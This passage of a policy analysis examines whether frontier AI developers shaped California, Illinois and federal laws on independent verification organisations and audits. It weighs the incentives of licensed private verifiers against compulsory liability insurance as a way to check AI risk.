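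The dropped audit duties come closest to meeting this standard. A yearly audit would have given the public a check it now lacks, and the California committee linked the requirement's removal to opponents' concerns. The opponents' argument was reasonable. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards and resources. Brundage and colleagues, who favour such audits, had said much the same about frontier AI.

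However, SB 53's audits would not have begun until 2030, which left more than four years to develop standards. When legislators later proposed to build the missing system through SB 813, TechNet, one of the associations behind the letter, opposed the bill, and the Chamber opposed it unless amended. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Companies that operate everywhere have a legitimate interest in consistent rules. The pattern is some evidence of weak capture, but it doesn't show which companies wanted the SB 53 audits removed or what they said in private.

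### Why developers supported the IVO laws

Developers' support for SB 813 and AB 1405 warrants suspicion because neither law requires them to buy an audit, and an audit could help them in court. SB 813 also requires the working groups that advise on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with safety experts. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, but they will help write the criteria for their own companies' auditors.

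OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that he had met one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors to support its IVO provision. The bill would override new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. That would probably displace the Illinois audit. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so a company that learned to build a dangerous model more cheaply could escape the rules.

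The innocent explanation is that responsible companies want their rivals to face the same burdens. A developer that spends three weeks on outside tests falls behind one that skips them, and a rule that applies to both removes that disadvantage. Executives may also believe their own warnings about AI. If this explanation is right, developers would support even rules that bind them.

At least one law, in Illinois, imposes a yearly audit on its own supporters. The FRONTIER Act would put its heaviest duties on the largest companies, the opposite of what Stigler's theory predicts for an industry trying to keep out small competitors. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

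Anthropic has asked for more than any of these laws contain. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory outside testing and a power to block unsafe releases, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. That agency's record with Boeing shows that regulators can be captured even after a good law passes. In an accompanying proposal, Anthropic suggested letting evaluators publish most of their criticism, requiring them to judge whether redactions were appropriate, and exploring government or pooled funding. A company seeking a compliant auditor would be unlikely to suggest such funding. But the proposal would still keep proprietary details confidential, and Anthropic made extensive use of its right to redact in the acceleration study.

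The timing also weakens the case that OpenAI's endorsement produced the California laws. OpenAI formally endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, after the legislature had passed them. Anthropic had declared its support in August. OpenAI may have lobbied earlier in private, but a public endorsement on signing day is better evidence that the company wanted to be on the winning side than that it helped produce the laws.

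The public record on the laws that developers supported doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing regulatory capture. It shows that the companies had something to gain, but it contains little evidence that they moved policy away from the public interest. The detailed regulations will provide a better test. If developers argue for narrow redactions and for someone else to choose the verifier, the innocent explanation for their support will look stronger.

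### Fathom's part in the drafting

Fathom, a policy non-profit, has promoted IVOs since June 2025. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that it also helped draft the federal FRONTIER Act and provided technical expertise. When that bill appeared, Fathom welcomed it as the most complete national framework yet for independent verification.

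One organisation helped write two of the main proposals and then praised one of them. This gives its ideas unusual influence, and legislators who rely on it may overlook alternatives such as insurance or a government inspectorate. The early version of SB 813 would have been particularly attractive to developers because it offered them protection in court.

But advocacy groups routinely help draft bills, and legislators with few technical staff often need that help. Fathom's role in drafting the bill therefore doesn't establish capture. A critic would have to show that Fathom was acting for the developers, for example because they funded or instructed it. The legislature also removed the strongest legal protection before passing SB 813, which moved the bill away from the industry's interest on that point.

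Audit and accounting firms have a stake in these bills, as do AI developers. SB 813's registered supporters included Eticas, an audit firm that could gain business from a larger market, as well as Children Now, Oakland Privacy and Mothers Against Media Addiction, groups with no obvious reason to help AI companies. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the registry's reporting and independence rules because a separate state board already regulates them. This avoids duplicate regulation but also makes it easier for accounting firms to enter the market.

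### The case for licensed private verifiers

Under the IVO model, a government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a low risk of catastrophic misuse, and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls this "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom turned his proposal into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers.

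Supporters of private verification argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies building them, and that a rule written today may be useless in two years. They say private verifiers can hire specialists and change their tests without waiting for a new statute, and that competition should reward those with better methods. Freedman adds that government oversight is essential, because without it evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

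The objection in AI Frontiers' title is that developers would hire their own referees. If developers choose their verifiers, verifiers will compete for their approval, and can win business with better tests, lower prices or a reputation for leniency. The government's licence excludes the worst verifiers but doesn't change what developers want from a verifier.

The FRONTIER Act would hold independent verification organisations (IVOs) accountable mainly through their licences. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a strong reason to record in writing any problems they find.

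How well the threat of losing a licence works depends on the chance of being caught. In an invented example, an IVO's licence is worth $50 million, and a client will withdraw $5 million of business if the IVO reports a fault. If the fault has a 5% chance of coming to light later, staying silent costs the IVO $2.5 million on average, which is less than it would lose by reporting. Above 10%, reporting is the better choice. If faults came to light only through catastrophes, which are rare, the chance would be very low. Officials could raise it by re-testing a random sample of the IVOs' work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

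A shortage of verifiers would weaken the threat further. If only two organisations could assess the largest developers, revoking one licence would leave every client with the other. The duty to retain an IVO also starts only after the government has licensed one with capacity for the work, so a market that is slow to develop would delay the whole scheme.

A simpler remedy would be for the government to assign the verifier and set the fee. That would keep the private specialists whom Hadfield and Ball want while preventing the developer from choosing a lenient one. However, the developer might get a verifier that knows little about its systems. Officials would also need to judge the verifiers' competence, and supporters of IVOs think governments lack the knowledge to do that.

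### Compulsory insurance as an alternative

AI Frontiers proposes that developers should have to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that covers the harm a model causes has a financial reason to find out how dangerous the model is. It could demand access before offering a policy, hire its own evaluators and charge careless developers more.

Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion of damage. If the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance each year of a loss that large, it needs an annual premium of at least $10 million. If an evaluation shows that the chance is 3%, it needs at least $30 million. An insurer that still charges $10 million to keep the client will lose money on average, whereas a certifier paid a flat fee may lose nothing by ignoring the same evaluation.

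This incentive stops at the policy's limit. If a fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 billion of damage and the policy pays at most $1 billion, the expected harm is $50 million but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. The insurer wouldn't spend $5 million on an evaluation to find the fault, although an evaluation that allowed the developer to fix it would prevent $50 million of expected harm. Raising the limit would help, but only up to the amount the insurer could pay without going bankrupt.

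Insurers would also have trouble setting the price, because they usually estimate risk from past claims and there are few comparable accidents involving frontier AI. Several developers might use the same flawed safety method, so an insurer could face many large claims at once. Some insurers would refuse cover, which would make compulsory insurance work like a ban. Others might underprice cover to win customers and discover the mistake only after a disaster.

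An insurer also cares only about harm it has to pay for. If nobody can prove which model helped an attacker, the developer may escape liability, and its insurer would then pay nothing. An insurer that found a serious fault would have no commercial reason to publish it, since the finding would help rivals price the same risk.

A law could require developers to carry insurance and have the insurers choose licensed verifiers who report to the government. Developers would then not choose their own verifiers, and officials would get information that insurers might otherwise withhold. For the largest risks, where the insurer's losses are capped, the government would still need to decide how much checking was enough.
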